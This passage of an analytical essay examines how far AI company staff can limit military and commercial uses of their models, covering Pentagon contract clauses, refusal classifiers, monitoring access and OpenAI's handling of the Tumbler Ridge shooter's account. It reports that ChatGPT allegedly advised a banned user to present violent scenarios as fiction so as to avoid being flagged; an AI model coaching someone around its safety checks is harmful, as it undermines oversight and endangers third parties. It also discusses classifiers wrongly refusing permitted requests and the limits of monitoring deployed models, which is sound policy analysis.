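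#### Does a supplier that refuses override them?

A supplier can obstruct an operation by cutting off a product that the military already relies on, or by declining to sell it. Only cutting off the product clearly puts the company's judgement in place of the government's, because a company that declines to sell leaves officials free to carry out the operation with somebody else's product. Altman seems to accept this, since he told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act.

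The Pentagon's best reply is that a company's refusal to sell works as a veto when there is nobody else to buy from. That was nearly the case in February 2026, when Anthropic was the only large commercial AI company whose models the Pentagon had approved, according to Goldman. But on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. If one of them withdrew now, the Pentagon would still have agreements with the other seven.

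Altman also told staff on 3 March that at least one other company, which he assumed would be Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, similarly argues in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that when one vendor declines, the government takes its requirements to another. This is hard to dispute after Maven, and it is a good reason to doubt that a refusal protects the people the technology would be used against.

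But the point about competitors is hard to reconcile with the complaint about overriding elected officials, because a company that refuses hasn't overridden anybody if a competitor steps in within hours. A defender of Altman could argue that a refusal is undemocratic if it works and pointless if it fails. The second half of that argument is weak because a pointless refusal wrongs nobody. A refusal could also have a partial effect, such as a delay or a better clause, that leaves the final decision with officials.

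#### Are employees less answerable than executives?

Voters elected neither Altman nor his staff, so if being unelected disqualifies someone from limiting what the military does with a model, it disqualifies both. Employees are slightly less accountable to the public than executives, since they answer to managers rather than to boards, shareholders, courts and the occasional congressional hearing. But ordinary management authority, not a democratic mandate, is what allows Altman to negotiate terms of use with the Pentagon while his researchers may not influence them. That may be reason enough, since somebody has to sign the contracts.

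Staff who protest may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues. The letter against Google's deal had about a thousand signatures by early May, in a company with well over 100,000 employees, and those who didn't sign may disagree with it or not care. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had communicated so little that many staff still did not know about the deal, and some did not know about the letter, so failing to sign is not evidence of support for the deal. A company worried about hearing only from a vocal minority could hold a secret ballot.

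Many objectors do not want to take part, which is different from claiming authority over the military. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. The researcher who spoke to Nolan feared that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people without enough oversight. People who knowingly contribute to a serious wrong bear some responsibility for it, even when an elected government ordered it.

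That gives employees a strong claim to withdraw their own work, but a much weaker one to stop colleagues from doing the work. It also gives them a reason to focus on general terms, because they can judge the uses the company has agreed to allow but cannot tell whether a secret operation is wrong or whether the model had any part in it.

Some objectors are only asking their employer to keep its promises. According to Transformer, DeepMind publicly pledged in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After Google removed its own pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Employees who hold him to that statement are relying on his judgement rather than replacing the voters' judgement with their own.

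### Why the argument does not settle general terms

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to individual operations. Staff in 2026 were mostly asking for general limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the argument does not apply to those requests unless someone can extend it.

Rutter borrows the phrase "regulation by contract" from legal scholars to describe a system in which companies and procurement officers privately negotiate the rules for AI in war. A founder can then decide, by conscience, rules that Congress should have written. This is a drawback of Anthropic's approach, but an all-lawful-use clause comes out of the same bargaining. Rutter does not want the Pentagon to dictate terms unchecked either. He proposes that an independent panel from industry, the military, government and civil society set binding standards. Without such a body, companies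 and their customers will go on setting the rules by contract, and a company has as much right as its customer to say what it will agree to. For example, software companies are not all obliged to help analyse purchased location data just because Congress has not banned buying it.

The red line on autonomous weapons is easier to defend, however, than the one on mass surveillance. Amodei's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons draw on the kind of technical expertise that the Pentagon told OpenAI it wanted to hear. His case against mass surveillance is mainly about democratic values. Engineers can explain what a model can assemble from scattered records, but they have no special standing on whether the state should be allowed to use models this way. On that question they are citizens with unusual leverage, so the worry about private judgement is stronger.

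### When a general limit stops one operation

Suppose a contract forbids using a model to select and attack targets without a person's approval. Eight months later, so many drones attack an American base that the crew cannot approve each shot in time. The model could run the defence, and this is the only current operation the limit prevents. Parnell would probably say the company is now dictating an operational decision.

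He would be mostly wrong, because the company wrote the limit before the attacks began and for every base, and the Pentagon agreed to it and could have bought another system for this job. It would be different if employees read about the base in the news and then pressed for the same clause at the next contract revision, because their purpose would be to stop one operation. Employees can test their own motives by asking whether they would want the same limit in a war they supported. Someone who would waive it for Ukraine but enforce it in Iran is choosing among operations, which Altman told staff they do not get to do.

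Even though the clause was general, the limit can still get people killed, and the crew at the base had no part in negotiating it. A defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the Pentagon's technology chief had pressed Anthropic on a similar case, asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei's answer began "You could call us".

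If Amodei did say that, it was a bad answer, because case-by-case approval would have drawn Anthropic into individual operations. It is much better to settle such cases in the contract. Anthropic seems to have tried, since Rutter writes that in December 2025 it agreed to allow missile and cyber defence. Safety teams can be especially useful during contract negotiations. They know where a model is likely to fail, so they can propose, for example, an exception that allows its use for shooting down incoming drones but not for firing at people.

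A company that wants to leave altogether also has to consider the soldiers who depend on its product. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon for as long as it took to bring in a competitor. He said uniformed officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, or longer. He has an obvious interest in making Claude sound indispensable, but even a much shorter setback could be dangerous during a war. This objection applies to employees who want their company to cut off service during an operation, but largely not to those who ask it to leave when a contract expires, as Google did with Maven.

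Technical safeguards are the hardest case to reconcile with Altman's position. Kahn reports that OpenAI's safeguards were to include classifiers that block any prompt they classify as likely to violate the company's red lines, and perhaps additional training to make the models resist such requests. Engineers set these rules in advance, but the software applies them one request at a time. It may therefore refuse a request from an officer at the base in the middle of an attack, even though nobody at OpenAI has formed an opinion about the attack. If the software wrongly blocks a permitted request, the officer is no better off than if someone at the company had vetoed it.

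Altman's promise that the government will not override refusals is therefore compatible with his remark about operational decisions only if the refusals follow limits the Pentagon knew about when it signed. An engineer who trained a model to refuse requests about Iran would be making an operational decision and hiding it from both the Pentagon and Altman.

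## What military contracts leave to the company and its safety staff

A refusal is easiest to defend when it follows limits that the Pentagon has agreed to, so the contract's wording matters. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its contract for classified networks, and an anonymous source has leaked a few sentences of Google's. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, has warned that nobody can understand such a contract without reading all of it. Later clauses often weaken earlier ones. Still, the excerpts show that the two companies kept very different amounts of control, at least on paper.

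### How to read a contract for what staff can still do

Employees keep some influence after a military contract is signed only if it gives their company a continuing role. If the customer simply promises not to use a model for mass surveillance, keeping the promise is up to the customer. But engineers who maintain the company's filters can affect every request that passes through them if the contract lets the company update those filters without asking. How much influence a contractual limit leaves to employees therefore depends partly on who would notice a violation and whether they could stop it without the customer's permission.

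It also matters which clause takes precedence when two conflict. A contract might promise the customer every lawful use in one clause and give the company control of its safeguards in another. An engineer whose filter blocks a lawful request can keep the filter only if the safeguards clause takes precedence. Most employees will never see either clause, but they can ask the company's lawyers which one takes precedence.

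### OpenAI's and Google's terms

The OpenAI wording comes from *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published on 28 February and expanded on 2 March after criticism from employees and the public. As of 3 March, the two sides had agreed on the extra language but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language soon afterwards, OpenAI's spokesperson sent only links to Altman's earlier statements. In September, another spokesperson said the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

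Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April by amending an existing contract. Google confirmed it the next day, according to The Next Web. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* explains that the deal's restrictions are known from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. That source may have had a motive to pick alarming details, whereas OpenAI chose its own excerpts and had an incentive to pick reassuring ones.

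| Point | OpenAI (28 February, amended 2 March) | Google (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Limits | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance; "will not" independently direct autonomous weapons where rules require human control | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
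| Safety stack | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion"; clause unpublished | Google must help change safety settings and filters when the government asks |
| Veto | Not mentioned in the excerpts | No right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
| Breach | OpenAI says it could terminate; clause unpublished | Not public |

Both contracts start from a clause that allows any lawful use. OpenAI's adds that use must be consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The mention of protocols may be the best published support for OpenAI's safeguards, though the excerpt doesn't specify whose protocols count. But a commander who finds those safeguards in the way could equally cite "operational requirements".

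The two companies' limits differ greatly in force, because lawyers normally read "shall not" as a duty and "should not" as a recommendation. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Decoder reported that legal experts also think the safety clauses can't be enforced. Google told Gizmodo that it remains committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may well be sincere, but this commitment gives it no claim against a customer who departs from the consensus.

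Google's sentence is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it explicitly mentions target selection. But the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control" can be read as applying to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, Google has not even stated an intention against mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight and control.

Google's contract bars it from vetoing lawful operations. Altman told OpenAI's staff much the same about their company, so the two companies are probably in the same position on individual operations. They differ more over safeguards. OpenAI says it can decide which ones to run. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's agreement requires it to help modify its safeguards at the government's request, so a Google engineer who built a filter could be assigned to loosen it.

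OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But a contractor usually cannot end a government contract because the government is in breach, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. Some kinds of agreement allow broader termination rights, and OpenAI may have negotiated one. Even then, executives would need to be confident a court would agree with them, since ending the contract wrongly could cost the company heavy damages. Staff can't end the contract themselves, but if they can see a breach, they might supply the evidence of it.

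Other companies' terms may also differ. The Pentagon's 1 May agreements with eight companies were for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Google's reported wording suggests otherwise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), Emil Michael told CNBC that companies have different views on guardrails, which are "negotiable" but must fit the government's values and restrictions. A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's deal includes language about civil liberties and constitutional rights. Employees who are told that the Pentagon's terms were take-it-or-leave-it can cite Michael's remark, although Anthropic's experience shows that negotiation has limits.

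### What the surveillance and weapons clauses forbid

OpenAI's first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but the ban applied only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. Under that wording, a location record that a broker sells to any buyer may not count as private information, and a search that follows any rule at all is arguably not "unconstrained".

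The March amendment is stronger. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists three of them, and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence adds that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by using commercially acquired personal data.

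Lawyers disagree about whether the words "consistent with applicable laws" introduce the ban on domestic surveillance or define it. If they only introduce it, the Pentagon has agreed not to use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance even where the law allows it. If they define it, the Pentagon has promised little more than to obey the law, which lets agencies buy Americans' location records without a warrant. The clause's second sentence supports the stricter reading, because there would be little point in mentioning commercial data if all lawful uses of it were exempt. But Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thinks a government lawyer could argue that "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain statement of what the clause prohibits.

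Tillipman thinks the amended text is better, but she also says the government "can drive a truck through" the word "intentionally." There is a precedent in US foreign-intelligence law, which bars the National Security Agency (NSA) from intentionally targeting Americans but lets it target a foreigner abroad and collect Americans' messages along the way. In 2011 a court approved rules that let the government search that collection for particular Americans, so it could read Americans' communications without violating the ban on intentional targeting.

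Suppose the defence analyst gives an OpenAI model purchased location data for 4,000 named residents of Ohio and asks it to rank them for surveillance. That looks deliberate, and the amended clause probably forbids it. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the analyst asks which phones in the data came near a suspected foreign agent, and the phones happen to belong to people in Ohio. The analyst could say that the foreign agent was the target. Carson also suggests that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require persistence over time, which would exclude a single query. The excerpt doesn't define "personal or identifiable information", so it is unclear whether location trails without names count when a model could easily work out whose they are.

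Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who examined the text, rightly called the amendment a significant improvement to the surveillance terms. It should stop the most blatant version of the analyst's request, though perhaps not a version with a more acceptable stated purpose. OpenAI's staff could reasonably ask for definitions of the disputed words, and for "this limitation prohibits" in place of "the Department understands". Neither change would stop the Pentagon from doing anything it says it wants to do.

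OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the agencies most likely to use it for mass surveillance. But OpenAI did not quote a contract clause confirming this, and intelligence staff also work in other parts of the military.

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line it is supposed to protect. OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract forbids a model to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control for a weapon, the clause does not cover it. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the relevant Pentagon directive asks only for an appropriate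 level of human judgment over the use of force and does not require a person to approve each attack.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that argument dubious on the public evidence. The contract's published text gives the objection some support, because it dates the directive (25 January 2023) only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control next year, its lawyers could argue that the contract no longer imposed it either.

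### Trained refusals and the "minimal refusal rates" document

Trained refusals keep working after a company can no longer see how its model is used. But the staff who trained them normally won't learn that the model has refused a request, or that it refused the wrong one, unless the customer tells them. Staff can block a whole category of requests in advance, but the Pentagon can demand changes or buy from another company.

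In September 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which The Intercept had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In one clause, the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number, P00003.

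An OpenAI spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon representative said the clause does not appear in any active contract, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if the clause had been in force in February and removed by September.

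There are reasons to doubt the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and the government did not mark any of the released documents as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that somebody might have confused the released files with the signed contract.

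OpenAI could be right, since agencies do release the wrong files and its denial is unusually specific. It could do much to settle the matter by publishing the relevant page of the signed contract. Until it does, the evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but not whether OpenAI agreed to supply one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It may have meant something milder, since the military has legitimate work that a consumer chatbot would refuse, much as the ordinary Claude refused some public-health prompts. But a target for the overall refusal rate would be a bad way to fix this, because every refusal would count against the company, including one that enforced a red line. A safety team would do better to negotiate over which requests a model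 should refuse.

If OpenAI's account is right, someone at the company objected to a clause in a draft and got it removed through ordinary contract review, before any petition or leak. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the objection came from the safety team, the lawyers or a senior executive.

### Classifiers and the claim to verify red lines

Classifiers can block a request or flag it for somebody to read. OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. This works only if the results reach somebody at OpenAI who can recognise a violation from them.

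Anthropic's experience casts doubt on whether monitoring results will reach anyone at the company. Judge Lin found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block requests and that Anthropic could not read the monitor's scores. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also told the appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deployed them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, gave a different account shortly after the talks collapsed. Relying partly on private sources, he wrote that Anthropic had engineers working with the military who could monitor queries, and that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely tolerated it. The two accounts are partly compatible if engineers saw some queries while helping users but the company had no standing access of its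 own.

Where the accounts conflict, the court record deserves more weight, even though Anthropic had a motive in court to play down its access. The Anthropic executive's question to a vendor about a military operation also suggests that this access was limited. According to a Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid on Venezuela. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. If the official is right, Anthropic's own staff were probably not reading the queries, because the executive would then have had little need to ask Palantir.

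OpenAI may have better access, since it says it runs the safety stack itself. But the cloud providers that hosted Claude for the Pentagon did not let Anthropic see the prompts, so cloud hosting alone does not guarantee access. OpenAI's access depends on who operates the servers and whether its cleared staff can read the alerts. The contract amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight" that might cover this, but the government redacted all of it.

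Even full access to the prompts would not show whether a use crossed a red line. If an analyst uploads 4,000 device numbers and asks which ones visited the same building, the text may not reveal whether the devices' owners live in Ohio or abroad. A classifier can catch an officer who openly asks a model to choose a target, but it cannot detect whether a person later checked the choice, or what happened to an answer after somebody copied it into another system.

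Google employees similarly warned in their letter against the April deal that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge because the work is classified. When Bloomberg News asked whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, even Amodei said he did not know. OpenAI's classifiers may well detect some violations, but the company has not shown that it can verify there are none. Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. He is a competitor who had just lost a contract, and OpenAI's terms do seem stronger than Google's, but his scepticism about verification is largely justified.

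A blocking classifier can stop a request without anyone at OpenAI seeing it, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI may keep one that blocks lawful requests. Mowshowitz reported that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared strongly about the all-lawful-use clause because they believed it would make it illegal to build safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, though he added that they might be mistaken. Tillipman asks which provision would take precedence if OpenAI's safety stack blocked a lawful use, and says the answer depends on contract language that the public has not seen. If the all-lawful-use clause takes precedence, OpenAI's "full discretion" is much narrower than the phrase suggests.

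### Cloud-only hosting

OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud gives staff some practical advantages. The company does not have to hand over a copy that could run for years on a drone, and engineers can in principle replace a faulty model in one place. They still cannot see individual uses unless they receive the logs, and Anthropic's experience makes it doubtful that they could change or withdraw the model without the Pentagon's approval.

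OpenAI argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, since it cannot depend on a distant server. But The Decoder points out that a drone could also get targeting decisions over a network from a model in the cloud. There might still be no person involved in the decision. Cloud-only hosting therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical, and the contract and the classifiers would have to prevent the others.

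Staff can use this restriction as an early warning. A request to put a model on aircraft or drones would conflict with OpenAI's public promises, and the engineers who had to adapt the model would probably hear about the request before the military used the model. Executives and the Pentagon would still decide whether to allow it, and they could negotiate a new agreement.

### Cleared staff on site

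OpenAI's published terms provide for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The researchers' role sounds more like advice and maintenance than approval, since OpenAI's post describes them as helping to improve the systems over time. OpenAI is very unlikely to be using "in the loop" as it is usually used in debates about weapons, to describe a person who approves each attack, because Altman has told employees that they do not make operational decisions.

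According to documents that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's February amendment provides for embedded engineers to help government employees set up and use its system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. An engineer there might learn far more about how officers use the model than anyone at headquarters. But the job is to make the system work for its users, and an engineer who keeps objecting to their requests may not be welcome for long.

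Secrecy also limits what a cleared employee can do with anything they learn there. A researcher who saw the analyst's ranking of Ohio residents could not describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, even if those colleagues had written the rule against it. The researcher would need a cleared manager or lawyer to take the matter up with the Pentagon. OpenAI's post does not explain how such a complaint would work, or whether a safety researcher could suspend a use while someone reviewed the complaint. If the researcher cannot suspend the use, the Pentagon and OpenAI's executives can overrule the researcher by continuing it.

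Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's on-site engineers helped with deployment and monitored queries, and that the company did not object to any military use. This is little evidence of whether the engineers had the power to stop a use, because they apparently never tried to. In OpenAI's contract, the oversight section, which is the part most likely to set out such a power, is redacted. The Intercept found no similar section in the Google or xAI documents it received, but those companies may still have one, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

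The contracts give staff a more definite role as advisers. The four companies that signed agreements in July 2025 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) all agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of upcoming models. Their engineers and policy experts were to join "tabletop exercises", in which participants play through realistic scenarios. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible deployment. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. OpenAI says it will also join a Pentagon working group on privacy and new capabilities.

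Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks such close integration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they impose. Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence. She prefers independent assessment. These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to rely on company staff alone, but a tester who has watched a model misidentify targets still has useful information for the officers who plan to use it. The contracts give that tester a chance to warn them, though the Pentagon can still use the model.

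## What safety teams can do about commercial use

OpenAI staff can read a flagged conversation on an ordinary ChatGPT account and close the account without asking anyone outside the company. They have much more power over such an account than cleared engineers have at the Pentagon, who can warn officers about a use but probably cannot stop it. OpenAI staff have less control over whether the company warns the police or which uses it allows.

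### How OpenAI handles misuse

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit threats, harassment, violence, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces them. Software scans messages and behaviour for possible violations, using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained reviewers then examine what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it on for a deeper investigation. For a serious violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once and may close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder penalties, such as warnings and limits on sharing content.

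Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

| Step | Who probably decides | What staff contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting detection thresholds | Engineers and policy staff | The choice of which cases anyone sees |
| Reviewing a flagged account | Trained reviewers | The decision itself, within written rules |
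| Banning an ordinary user | Reviewers or their managers | Usually the decision itself |
| Suspending a large business customer | Senior managers or executives | Evidence and a recommendation |
| Warning the police | Investigators and lawyers, with disputed cases going to leaders | A recommendation that leaders can reject |
| Changing the criteria for a warning | Executives | Hard cases and draft wording |

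OpenAI's policies do not name who signs off on each step, so the middle column is partly inference.

There are too many cases for executives to decide most of them themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, so a manager has little room to overrule a reviewer. No comparable federal law requires OpenAI to report a user who seems likely to shoot somebody. The same page gives no figure for the threats of violence that the company refers to police.

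Engineers affect the outcome before a reviewer sees anything, because they choose how suspicious a message or image must look before the software flags it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new classifier to detect images of child abuse. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images but caught just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Such an improvement gives reviewers more time for difficult cases, and probably no executive has to approve the details. OpenAI also said it would give users who try to generate such material a 24-hour suspension. It permanently bans repeat offenders.

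Investigators also look for organised misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 it had closed accounts it tied to romance scams, Chinese police and influence operations, one of which had tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) adds that "a small set" of accounts, probably from China, had asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings. OpenAI didn't need a customer's consent to remove these accounts. But the operators also used social media accounts and other tools, so a ban did not necessarily end their operation. It is also hard to judge how much misuse the investigators stop without a more exact number than "a small set".

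Business customers are harder to deal with, because the account holder may not be the person misusing the model. Suppose a debt collector builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, and the chatbot starts threatening borrowers. A reviewer can recognise the threats as a violation, but suspending the firm would also cut off its legitimate conversations with thousands of other borrowers and cost OpenAI revenue, so the reviewer will probably have to persuade a manager. It would help to propose something narrower than suspension, such as a deadline for fixing the chatbot.

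### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that its systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that it had banned her without telling the police (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

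#### Who recommended what, and who decided

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) was the first to report the internal debate. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. The newspaper relied on unnamed people for these details. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring her account to police, but said the account did not meet its criterion of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

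Victims and witnesses have since made more specific allegations in 30 complaints filed on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators out of concern for the company's image. One plaintiff makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet show it first-hand.

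Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not deny that the investigators had recommended a referral. British Columbia's government makes the same allegation in its own lawsuit, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and says leaders declined to refer the case because it did not meet a "higher threshold". It is therefore very likely that some staff recommended a referral and someone senior to them refused, but the evidence that Lehane was involved is much weaker.

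OpenAI had a respectable reason for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the company argued "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent scenarios and that five of those users go on to attack somebody. Reporting everyone would send the police to 9,995 people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell, and some of those visits would go badly.

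But the employees who wanted to call the police were proposing to report only one user, whose messages they had read and thought were different. A rule that requires signs of an imminent plan gives little weight to that kind of judgement, even though OpenAI employs reviewers to exercise it.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. That history might have led them to take a warning from OpenAI seriously, or one more warning might have changed little.

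The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her on that account to present violent scenarios as fictional so that the system would not flag her again. If that is accurate, OpenAI's own product helped a banned user get around its safety team.

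#### What changed afterwards

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new criteria if it found the account today.

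The company had therefore reached the same answer that some of its employees gave in June, but that does not show that they caused the change. O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it began before the shooting. The June debate may have prompted this work, but she credited outside experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and did not mention the debate.

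OpenAI also promised in the letter to set up a direct contact for Canadian police and to get better at catching banned users who return. These promises look more like the result of government pressure, since OpenAI made them two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. In March Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

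The lawsuits have not yet established who made the June decision. There were 41 by November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI began filing dozens of motions to dismiss them in September (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It has also asked to move the case to British Columbia, and the judge will hear that request on 17 December.

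On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs with only narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs are due to be released on 8 December. They should help outsiders judge whether the employees' alarm was reasonable, but only internal messages or testimony could show who overruled them and why.

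OpenAI's lawyers also argue that the company had no duty to warn anyone. California law can require psychotherapists to act on a patient's credible threats, and one plaintiff, whose wife was among the victims, wants to hold OpenAI to a similar duty. The company replied that it should not have to meet a therapist's standard, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). If the plaintiff wins, executives who reject a reviewer's recommendation will take a legal risk, and reviewers will have much more leverage.

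Legislation could also strengthen safety teams' influence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises the present system for letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Canada's Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies adopt crisis protocols for cases involving violence, but it was not yet law in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). These protocols would not necessarily require companies to call the police.

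### The plan for sexual content in ChatGPT

Employees disagreed with their leaders about how to apply a rule in the Tumbler Ridge case, and about what the rule on sexual content should be.

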